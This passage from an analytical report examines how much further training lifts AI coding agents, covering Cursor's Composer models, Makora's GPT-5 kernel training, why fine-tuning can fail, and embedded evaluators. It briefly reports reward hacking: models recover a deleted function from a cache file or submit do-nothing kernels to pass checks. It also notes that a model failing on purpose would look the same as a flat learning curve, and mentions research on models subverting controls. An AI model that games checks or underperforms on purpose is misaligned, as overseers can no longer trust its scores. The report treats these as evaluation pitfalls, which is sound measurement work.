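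*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers even less familiar work, in which agents repair software while also looking at screenshots and clicking through the running program. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on replays of correct solutions to 27 of 36 web development tasks and tested it on the other nine, where its score rose from 11.1% to 33.3%.

In other words, it solved three tasks instead of one. A model that solves two such tasks in nine on average would score one or less about a third of the time and three or more about as often. The paper also contradicts itself on which tasks these were. The main text refers to the nine held-out tasks, but the reproducibility statement refers to results on training tasks. In that case, the same percentages would mean 3 and 9 out of 27 and would show little about new problems. The researchers call the result an early indication, which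 seems right.

### Familiar tasks and missing failures

Familiarity with the task explains only part of these differences. Training added 1.8 points to Qwen3-Coder-30B in *SWE-MeM* and 21.6 points to Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro in *SPROUT*, although the developers of both models had already trained them on software repair. The models, tests and methods all differ. *SWE-MeM* relied mainly on the model's own successes, while *SPROUT* also turned the model's failures into new successes. On unfamiliar work, the translation result is the only large gain measured on more than ten test tasks.

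Published results probably also make gains look more common than they are. Each of these papers introduces a new method, scaffold, data set or benchmark, and researchers whose training produces no gain have little to publish. If many groups tried methods with no real effect, had a random measurement error with a standard deviation of two points, and published only when the score rose by more than two points, about one in six would publish. Their average published gain would be three points, all of it error. A single report of a two- or three-point gain is therefore weak evidence that training helped. Du and colleagues' gains of six to nine points in three scaffolds are much harder to explain this way.

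These papers report failures mostly as comparisons that make the main method look better, such as the two data sets that harmed GLM-4.5 and the standard method's losses on Deep-SWE and Terminal-Bench. Such results may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers probably spent less effort on getting the comparison methods to work. Unusually, the translation study reports that its own finished model got worse on a different kind of task.

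Most models in these studies have around 30 billion parameters, since larger models cost much more to train. They also tend to score well below the best open models before tuning, which leaves more room to improve. Hardly any outsider can afford to fine-tune a model like Kimi K3, so these results provide little evidence of how much the strongest open models could still gain.

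## Company-scale further training: Composer 2 and GPT-5

Two companies have further trained much stronger models for their own products, and both report large gains. Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build, turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 in March 2026. A month earlier, Makora, which builds software that writes code for graphics processors, published results from training GPT-5 for that job. Composer 2 shows a large gain over Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's private tasks, but almost no gain on one public benchmark when compared with Moonshot's own score. Makora's tuned model wrote correct programs far more often, but they ran only slightly faster.

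### The version of Kimi K2.5 that Cursor used

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", a term that often means a model straight after pretraining, before any agent training. If Cursor had started from such a version, Composer 2 would show only that Cursor's agent training worked better than Moonshot's for Cursor's purposes, which is not a residual gain.

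The evidence suggests that Cursor built Composer 2 on the finished model. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot announced that it was releasing the "post-trained" weights, which already include the model's agent training. The model's entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates how open AI models are, lists no earlier weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the May 2026 announcement of the next version, describes both Composer models as built on the same "open-source checkpoint". A little doubt remains because a commercial partner could in principle receive unpublished weights, and Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised partnership.

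Cursor used far more computing power than any outsider described so far. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training therefore used roughly three times as much as the base.

Cursor's training would cost roughly $24 million at $2 per H100 hour, or six times as much as the entire training of gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, including the training of Kimi K2. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Cursor's training, at three times that, would take about 12 million hours on H100 processors running at 40% of their rated speed. The actual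 cost could be quite different, since Cursor used newer processors and less precise arithmetic. But this is clearly not the "modest further effort" that defines latent capability, so Composer 2 is mainly evidence of headroom at a very large budget.

### Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning

In the first stage, continued pretraining, the model again learns to predict the next token, this time on a large dataset of mostly code. Cursor used sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then extended them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano describes the amount of training as almost on the scale of pretraining. That much next-token training may well have weakened some of the agent habits Moonshot had taught the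 model. If so, part of Cursor's later agent training replaced Moonshot's instead of adding to it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning in Cursor's own scaffold. The model attempts tasks with the tools Cursor's customers use. It can read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. The tasks resemble what users typically ask for, including many kinds of work that public benchmarks leave out. Cursor uses each task only once and favours harder ones as training goes on.

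Like Golubev and colleagues, Cursor scores every attempt against others at the same task, but it does not divide the result by the group's standard deviation. When all the attempts at a task succeed, their rewards may differ by only about 0.01 because some are a little tidier. Dividing by such a small standard deviation would give these differences as much weight as the difference between success and failure.

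The reward also includes a penalty for effort,

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort costs $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which shrinks as the attempt gets longer. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy requests while still working for a long time on hard ones. This suits a commercial product, but it means that Composer 2's scores are probably not the highest that the same budget could have produced. Someone who didn't care about speed or price could drop the penalty.

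Cursor also trains the model to summarise its own work when a task no longer fits in its context window, and then to continue from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training favours summaries that preserve the information later steps need.

### Gains on public and private tasks

CursorBench, the company's private benchmark, consists of tasks from its own engineers' work. In one, an engineer complains that a job ends with an error although its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with server logs, ignore unrelated warnings, and work out that a build tool has translated one line wrongly, so that an old error survives into later attempts. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185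 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks.

Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 in its own scaffold. The table also includes Moonshot's scores for Kimi K2.5 on the two public benchmarks, which NVIDIA also lists in its documentation.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, tested by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Gain over Cursor's figure | Gain over Moonshot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | 25.3 | none |
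| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain over Moonshot's figure is two tasks out of 300. Cursor's researchers accept this comparison and call the two models' performance on that test similar. On Terminal-Bench, most of the gain remains whichever figure is used as the baseline.

The gain on CursorBench is three times the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, but the gap between strong and weak models is also wider on CursorBench. GPT-5.4 scored highest on all three tests among the models Cursor ran in its own scaffold. It led Kimi K2.5 by 27.9 points on CursorBench and by 11.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 closed about nine tenths of this gap on CursorBench and about three quarters on each public test. By this measure, Cursor's training helped only somewhat more on its private tasks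 than on the public ones.

It should help more there, because the training tasks imitate the same kind of work in the same scaffold. Cursor also used CursorBench to guide its decisions throughout training, which can favour choices that suit those particular tasks even if the model never trains on them. Because the tasks are private, nobody outside the company can check the result, but Kimi K2.5 and its competitors are also less likely to have seen the answers, as can happen with public benchmarks.

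### New knowledge, a familiar scaffold and better agency

Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's scaffold than in Moonshot's tests. GLM-5, another open model, lost 6.4 points in Cursor's scaffold, while two versions of Claude Opus lost only 2.0 and 2.4. For this benchmark, Cursor prompts the model to solve the reported issue but gives no instructions about writing or running tests. Kimi K2.5 may have needed that guidance, whereas Composer 2 was trained to work without it. Almost all of Composer 2's 8.6-point gain could therefore come from learning to work in Cursor's scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, this could explain only 3.5 of the 14.4 points gained.

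The effect is harder to estimate on CursorBench because no score from another scaffold exists. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% on it without any training by Cursor, which shows that a strong model can do well in an unfamiliar scaffold. However, Cassano says that some of Cursor's tools are hard to describe in a prompt and that training teaches the model the best way to use them. Testing Composer 2 in Moonshot's scaffold would help separate familiarity with Cursor's scaffold from general ability, but Cursor offers the model only in its own products.

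New knowledge also contributed. Cursor gave three versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained them all with identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. This supports the idea that better knowledge of code makes agent training more productive. However, the experiment used only three versions of a much smaller model and measured reward during training instead of benchmark scores, so it can't show how many of Composer 2's 25 points came from that knowledge.

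The clearest sign of better agency is the gain of nearly 11 points over Moonshot's figure on Terminal-Bench. The benchmark's tasks cover a wide range of command-line work, and some are more like abstract puzzles than the requests Cursor's customers make. The gain is therefore hard to explain by a familiar scaffold or by more knowledge of code.

Cursor ignored agent benchmarks when it chose a starting model, because it had found that reinforcement learning can change agent skills drastically. It instead tested each model's knowledge of code libraries, how well it kept track of many edits to a file, and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which came first only in the knowledge test but also ran efficiently on the company's systems. GLM-5 was the better agent in Cursor's scaffold, scoring 42.7% on CursorBench before further training. If Cursor is right, a model's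 initial agent score is a poor guide to how well it would perform after training by a developer with this much money. But Cursor trained only one candidate at full scale, so GLM-5 might have scored even higher after the same training.

### Rising average and best-of-k scores

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more reliable at what it can already do. For example, a model that solves 40 of 100 tasks on half its attempts and never solves the other 60 would average 20% on single attempts and reach 40% with enough retries. The score with retries is called best-of-k, or pass@k. Training that only made the model more reliable could double its single-attempt average to 40% without changing its best-of-k score. It might even lower the best-of-k score by making the attempts more alike.

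Cursor measured both scores on a test set that included CursorBench tasks and found that they rose throughout reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. Tencent saw a similar pattern after agentic mid-training of its much smaller model.

That reading is plausible but goes slightly further than the evidence. A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts will succeed at least once in eight tries only about 8% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 20%, that figure becomes 83%, so the best-of-eight score would rise sharply even though the model could already solve the task occasionally. Only a much larger number of attempts before training could show whether the model was unable to solve it. For someone with a limited number of attempts, the difference hardly matters, because the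 model can now solve tasks it would almost never have solved before.

### More from the same checkpoint in Composer 2.5

In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, trained from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Composer* page compares it with its predecessor.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 7.6 |
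| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 6.1 |

Composer 2's score on CursorBench is lower here than in March because version 3.1 has harder tasks, so the 63.2% is not comparable with the earlier 61.3%. The public results are more informative. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the lead over Moonshot's own score grew from 0.7 points in March to 6.8 points two months later, or about 20 tasks. Moonshot had therefore left more to gain there than Composer 2's March result suggested. Over the same period, the lead on Terminal-Bench grew from 10.9 to 18.5 points.

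The additional gain took a lot of compute. Cursor states that its own training accounts for 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, nearly six times as much as the base model received. If Cursor counts compute the way Robinson did in March, it had almost doubled the amount of its own training.

Cursor also changed the training tasks. During training, the model began to solve most of them, and reinforcement learning teaches a model little from tasks it already solves. Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks as training progressed, and used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The model sometimes found shortcuts, in one case recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Such shortcuts, which Cursor found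 with monitoring tools, show that a rising reward can overstate what a model has learned.

Another change addressed mistakes that barely affect the final reward. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of good calls, the overall reward barely discourages the error. Cursor now inserts a hint at that point in the trajectory, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. Because the training targets come from the model itself, this part of the training reinforces something it could already do when reminded.

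After Cursor's training, Composer 2.5 also did well on tests the company did not write. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model scored 63 on the coding agent index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's Codex, but both scored lower than Composer 2.5 when they ran in Cursor's scaffold.

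### Training GPT-5 to write GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one part of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Writing a fast one takes detailed knowledge of the hardware. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) describes how Makora trained GPT-5 to write kernels. The model receives a program written with PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and must write a kernel in the language Triton that gives the same results.

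Makora collected practice problems from public code, removed those that closely resembled its test problems, and trained the model on 1,000 of the rest. The training set contained no model answers. GPT-5 wrote its own kernels, and Makora's system compiled them, compared their outputs with the original program's and measured their speed. A kernel that failed earned nothing, and a correct one earned

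$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+s-1.8)}},$$

where $s$ is its speed relative to code from TorchInductor, PyTorch's automatic compiler. A correct but extremely slow kernel earns about 0.31, one that matches the compiler earns 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.77.

On 264 test problems, the share of correct kernels in a single attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share that ran faster than the compiler's version rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. The average speed of the correct kernels rose from 0.73 to 0.81 times the compiler's, so they were still slower on average. The reward explains much of why correctness improved more than speed. Going from 0.73 to 0.81 adds only about 0.02 to the reward, while turning a failed kernel into a correct one adds at least 0.31. Tehrani and colleagues also note that the tuned model solved more of the hard problems, where a large speed-up is less likely, which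 lowers the average.

When the tuned model could revise its kernel twice after seeing the errors, its success rate rose from 77.0% to 83.7%. The other models generally improved with more attempts too, but the tuned model stayed ahead of both Claude Opus 4.5, which came second, and untuned GPT-5. Over three attempts, then, letting GPT-5 correct its own mistakes did not replace training.

Only part of this counts as agent fine-tuning, because the model did not use tools during the training that produced these results. Makora later gave the tuned model web search, a kernel tester and a database of earlier kernels, and it reached 91.3% in three attempts. The database can supply a working kernel for the same problem, so that score measures more than the model's own skill. Makora's complete agent, which generates many candidates and selects among them, solved up to 97.4% of the problems and produced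 kernels 2.12 times as fast as the compiler's on average. Most of the speed therefore came from searching through many attempts. Tehrani and colleagues did not run the complete agent with untuned GPT-5, so the agent's results don't show how much the training contributed.

The tuned model could also cheat, for example by calling PyTorch's existing function and adding a kernel that changes nothing. Makora used an automatic code check and a second copy of GPT-5 to catch such answers. Any that slipped through would inflate the gain, although it would take many to account for 33 points.

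### Well-matched problems and models that stopped improving

Makora also trained GPT-5 on smaller sets of problems and tested each version on 166 problems from KernelBench, the benchmark its main test was based on.

| Training problems | Correct kernels |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1% |
| 100 random ones from public code | 41.0% |
| 100 from KernelBench | 56.6% |
| 1,000 from public code | 58.4% |

Training on a hundred problems from the same benchmark as the test raised the score almost as much as training on a thousand other problems, with a difference of only three test problems. The model had no solutions to copy, so it could learn only from kernels it could already write some of the time. The 20-point rise from a hundred problems is therefore good evidence of latent capability, and it took far fewer resources than Cursor's gain.

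This result suggests that 264 practice challenges were not necessarily too few in OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment with gpt-oss, which found almost no improvement. But OpenAI reserved the professional challenges for its test, so its experiment may be more like Makora's training on a random set of 100, which added about five points.

Makora tried the same kind of training on Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and their rewards soon stopped rising. The models could write working kernels for only some problems. On the rest, nearly every attempt failed and earned zero, which gave them nothing to learn from. Weak models' large early gains in bug repair relied on trajectories from a stronger teacher. Without a teacher, a weaker model can gain less than a strong one, even though its low score leaves more room for improvement.

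Tehrani and colleagues think smaller models would first need supervised training on kernel code, but good examples are scarce. One large public collection of code has about 96 million Python samples, while KernelBook, a set of PyTorch programs with matching Triton code, has 18,162. A compiler can generate more examples, but a model trained to imitate a compiler is unlikely to write kernels that run faster than the compiler's.

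## Why further training can fail although capability remains

A shortage of successful attempts held back Makora's small Qwen models. Training can also yield little for other reasons, even when a different run at the same price would raise the score a lot. The examples may be worse than the model's own way of working, earlier training may have left the model hard to adjust, or the outsider may lack the access or computing power for a better method. An evaluator who records more than the final score can often distinguish these cases from a model with little left to gain.

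### Teachers that make a good agent worse

Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, whether or not they helped to solve the task. If the model gives a token a probability of $\pi$, the push on that token's score inside the network is proportional to $1-\pi$, so a token at 0.01 gets about ten times the push of one at 0.9. Most of the training therefore goes into the places where the teacher writes differently from the model. These differences are largely missing skills if the agent is weak, but if it is strong, many are only habits, such as shorter plans or a different order of steps, and learning them can displace habits that worked better.

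The tool-renaming study by Gu and colleagues includes a striking case in its results with the original tool names. They trained four models on the same public collection of trajectories and tested them in ten environments. The pattern is clearest in five of those environments.

| Environment | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 28.3 → 85.8 | 16.0 → 86.5 | 10.8 → 86.4 | 9.6 → 88.9 |
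| Science experiments in a text game | 48.3 → 82.2 | 38.7 → 84.7 | 60.1 → 86.2 | 54.6 → 81.2 |
| Weather questions | 10 → 20 | 50 → 20 | 65 → 40 | 75 → 60 |
| Maze | 8 → 4 | 16 → 8 | 80 → 16 | 100 → 32 |
| Wordle (word guessing) | 4 → 0 | 44 → 8 | 88 → 20 | 100 → 32 |

In shopping and science, all four models ended up with nearly the same high score, regardless of where they started. In the maze and Wordle, they all ended up with low scores, and the models that had started highest lost the most. These results are consistent with training having replaced each model's own approach with a common one that suits only some environments. One guess is that the examples taught the Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before acting, a briefer style.

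Averaged over all ten environments, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 64.8 to 61.6 after further training. Using the better of the two versions in each environment would give an average of 77.1, so the model had room to improve by at least 12 points. This one training run had already produced those gains in some environments, but larger losses in others hid them in the overall average.

Long tasks add another problem because the student practises only in situations that the teacher encountered. If the student has a 2% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step, only about 13% of attempts stay on it for 100 steps. In the rest, the student faces situations that the examples may not cover. A model that learned to recover from its own mistakes during its developer's training may handle these situations worse after being trained to imitate a teacher.

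Training on the model's own successes avoids most of this harm but teaches it less. In *SWE-MeM*, the supervised stage added only 0.4 points. Unfamiliar style isn't always the obstacle, since gpt-oss's score still didn't improve when OpenAI had it reword its teacher's messages before training on them.

To check for a bad teacher, an evaluator can compare results task by task. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks both before and after training. If it had little room to improve, it should solve mostly the same 60, with about as many changes as between two runs of the untuned model. If it gained 15 tasks and lost 15 others, and that is well beyond the normal variation between runs, the training taught it something useful but damaged something else. A better mixture of examples, or reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, might keep the gains without the losses.

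### Practice tasks that give no signal

Reinforcement learning avoids the teacher problem, but the model learns nothing from a group of attempts at a task if they all succeed or all fail. How often this happens depends on $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and $k$, the number of attempts in the group.

If the attempts are independent, all of them succeed with probability $p^k$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance that the task teaches nothing is

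$$z = p^k + (1-p)^k.$$

With 16 attempts and $p=0.01$, the chance of an uninformative group is about 0.85, nearly all of it from the second term, $0.99^{16}$. With $p=0.95$, the chance is about 0.44, nearly all of it from the first term, $0.95^{16}$. With $p=0.5$, both terms are $0.5^{16}$, and the chance is only about 1 in 33,000.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | No signal, 8 attempts | No signal, 16 attempts | No signal, 64 attempts |
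|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0% |

Suppose an evaluator has 200 hard tasks, each with a success rate of 0.1%, and can make 16 attempts at each. Those 3,200 attempts will produce about three successes, so about 197 of the tasks will contribute nothing to training. Making more attempts per task would make each one more likely to contribute, but if the total stays at 3,200, the expected number of successes is the same however the evaluator divides the attempts. At a success rate of 1%, 3,200 attempts would produce about 32 successes on roughly 30 tasks.

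Even when a success turns up, progress from a low starting point is slow. In the simplest case, where a single yes-or-no choice decides the outcome and training follows the average reward, the success rate $p$ rises at a speed proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$, which is about 640 times slower at 1% than at 50%. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as Golubev and colleagues do, reduces this factor to about 130 for large groups. The learning curve can therefore stay almost flat for a long time before rising steeply, and a small training budget may run out during the flat part.

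A model's average score doesn't show how many tasks an outsider can usefully train it on. If a model scores 50% because it solves every task half the time, nearly every group of 16 attempts at a task will be informative. If it scores 50% because it solves half the tasks 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, it will learn nothing from 85% of the groups. A model that has already practised on similar tasks is probably closer to the second case.

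Several methods can recover some of the signal. *SPROUT*, by Liu and colleagues, starts attempts partway through the task. If a task has two hard steps and the model completes each one 10% of the time, a full attempt succeeds 1% of the time. An attempt that starts after the first step succeeds 10% of the time, and the share of groups without a signal falls from 85% to 19%. Another method is to give partial credit, as Fang and colleagues' reward for finding faulty code does, though the model may learn to collect the credit without finishing the task. A penalty for effort, like Cursor's, lets a model learn something even from a group in which every attempt succeeds.

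An evaluator can check for this cause by recording the share of groups with mixed results throughout the run. If nearly all groups failed, the run had little chance to show what the model could learn, so a flat score is weak evidence of a limit. A model that failed on purpose would produce the same pattern. If nearly all groups succeeded, the practice tasks were too easy, and harder ones might still have taught the model something. The reward has to stay flat over a long run with many mixed groups before the result starts to suggest that the method can add little more.

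### Pretraining that makes weights fragile

A model's earlier training can also make it respond badly to any later change. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* using OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned many of these checkpoints to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining performed better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on reasoning questions. It performed roughly as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

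Later published checkpoints have trained on more text, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also falls during pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own very small models (15 to 90 million parameters) and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

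A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. Such a network learns the features of its data one after another, starting with the strongest. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of the $n$th feature, $d$ the size of the network's input and $\gamma$ the size of the noise that someone later adds to the weights. Learning the $n$th feature then changes the error after the noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

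For a strong feature this bound is negative, so learning the feature can still help. Once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, the bound is positive, and each further feature adds more damage than benefit. Before noise is added, the same feature improves the network, so the untuned score does not predict this damage. Larger changes to the weights make the turning point come earlier.

An outsider can make smaller changes by lowering the learning rate, but may then teach the model too little. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small model, very long pretraining eventually worsened results on the fine-tuning task itself in two of six cases, both text classification. Fine-tuning on mathematics or code did not show this decline, but it still did growing damage to the models' ability to predict web text. For an outsider who wants a better coding agent, these results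 suggest that side effects are a greater risk than failing to learn the task.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to today's large agents. The problem did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model's problems began at around 2,500. Kimi K2.5 was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which is about 30 per parameter, or roughly 940 per parameter active at a time. If the ratio is what matters, Kimi K2.5 may be well below the level where problems begin, and Cursor's large gains from training it further show that it could still learn a great deal. Springer and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning or models already trained as agents.

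Later work suggests that increasing a model's size delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines a related effect, in which a network gradually loses the ability to adapt efficiently to new data. This happened in models with over 100 million parameters trained on natural text, even when the mixture of text stayed the same. Larger models kept the ability for longer, but that time grew more slowly than model size.

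The developer's pretraining choices also affect how a model responds to fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step of pretraining. In some cases, a higher setting made the pretrained model worse at predicting text but better after fine-tuning. Two models that score the same as released may therefore respond quite differently when an outside team fine-tunes them with the same recipe.

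An evaluator can test whether fragile weights explain a small gain by teaching the model something it cannot already know, such as an invented command language. If the model learns this quickly without losing points on other tests, it is still easy to train, and its small gain in bug repair must have another explanation. If it learns slowly at low learning rates and forgets other skills at high ones, fragile weights are a likely cause. The result is most informative when compared with that of an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which is possible with the *K2-Horizon* models.

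### Attempts that become too similar

Reinforcement learning may create a different obstacle by making a model's attempts more alike. Suppose that 70% of a set of bugs can be fixed only with approach A and the other 30% only with approach B, and that the model cannot yet tell which approach a bug needs. At first it tries A on 70% of its attempts and B on 30%, and fixes 58% of the bugs on average. Because A earns more reward overall, training might increase A's share of attempts to 99%, which would raise the average score to about 70%.

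The developer has gained nearly 12 points. The success rate has risen from 70% to 99% on bugs that need A, but fallen from 30% to 1% on bugs that need B. For both kinds of bug, the share of groups of 16 attempts from which the model learns nothing has risen from 0.3% to 85%. The model could still gain 30 points by learning to choose the right approach, but an outsider's reinforcement learning would hardly ever produce the successes needed to teach it this.

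Real training is less extreme, and developers can limit the effect by keeping the new model close to the old one, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. In contrast to this effect, Cursor and Tencent both found that best-of-k scores rose along with single-attempt scores during agent training.

Such averages can still hide narrowing on some tasks. A model may learn to solve 50 new tasks but almost stop using the approach that used to solve 10 others. Tencent also made only eight attempts per task, which would miss most rare successes. Neither company tested whether the finished model was easier or harder for an outsider to improve than an earlier version. But training gpt-oss-20b produced large gains in search, so earlier reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent further progress.

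An evaluator can check for narrowing by making the attempts more varied, for instance by increasing the randomness of the model's output or asking for a different approach each time. If 64 varied attempts solve many tasks that 64 ordinary ones miss, the model has abilities that it rarely uses by default, and training on those successes could make it use them more often. If the varied attempts solve almost no additional tasks, narrowing is a less likely explanation. Too much randomness also causes mistakes, so the evaluator should try several settings.

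### Models that outsiders can train

Open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and gpt-oss are the strongest that a newcomer can train by any method, if they can afford the hardware. Access to closed models is much more limited. By May 2026, OpenAI was winding down its fine-tuning platform and had closed it to new users, though existing users could still start training jobs for some months. Its public documentation listed reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a model from April 2025. Makora trained the stronger GPT-5, so at least one customer evidently had broader access.

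The service also restricts the kind of training. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores answers. The platform samples several responses to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This resembles the one-step decision problem of chat training. The documentation describes no way for the model to work through a long task in the customer's own sandbox, as it would in agentic reinforcement learning. A small gain from this service would therefore be weak evidence of how much agent training could improve the same model.

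Outsiders also have far less computing power, with Cursor the main exception. The $2,000 that Shen and colleagues spent on their coding agent would rent a high-end processor for about 1,000 hours at $2 an hour, while OpenAI used 2.1 million hours to train gpt-oss-120b. In reinforcement learning, Chroma's run of about 235,000 attempts was large for an outside project, but Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for Kimi K3. Even if each sandbox hosted only one attempt, Moonshot made more than 200 times as many attempts as Chroma. On tasks that a model solves once in 100,000 tries, Chroma's run would produce two or three successes and Moonshot's about 500.

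If the budget is limiting the gain, the gain should keep growing as spending rises. If a run at half the budget adds three points and one at the full budget adds six, the evaluator has stopped too early to learn much about headroom. If both add three, the recipe has probably reached its limit, unless most practice tasks still give no signal. To test the effect of a restricted service, the evaluator can train an open model twice, once under the same restrictions and once without them. A much larger gain without them would show that the restrictions can hide headroom.

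### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices with access to unreleased models, could in principle get around both limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members get company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. That may include fine-tuning if those teams do it themselves, but EconoTimes doesn't mention it. Access to internal tools also doesn't guarantee the permission and processors needed for a long training run.

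On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The plans focus mostly on whether models behave as intended, and less on how capable they could become. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

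Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its six-week project. Staff can use a handful of models, read the models' unedited reasoning and run some of their own tests, and OpenAI pays for the computing power. The listed access does not include fine-tuning. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

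METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to allowing further training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR design its own "elicitation experiments" on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Elicitation often includes fine-tuning, but the access listed is for sampling checkpoints, which means running them without changing their weights. So there is no clear public evidence that any of these evaluators is allowed to fine-tune a frontier model.

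Critics also object to the limits on contact with staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. This matters for elicitation because staff know which training methods worked and which failed, and an evaluator without that knowledge may spend a limited budget rediscovering it.

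Checkpoints are useful even to someone who is allowed to run them but not train them. METR could give the same hard tasks to an early and a late checkpoint from one reinforcement learning run, with several hundred attempts at each task. If the early checkpoint sometimes solved tasks that the late one never did, that would be direct evidence that training had narrowed the range of tasks a frontier model can solve. It would also identify the tasks on which further training might recover a lost ability.

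## Noise, ceilings and cheating in measured gains

An evaluator who finds a small gain must first check whether it is larger than the test's random error. Large gains also need checking, because faulty tests and cheating can raise a model's score without making the model more capable.

### The smallest gain a test can detect

METR's scaffold improvements raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38% on 195 tasks. Suppose that the tasks are independent and count equally, and that chance affects the two scores separately. The standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone typically produces, is then

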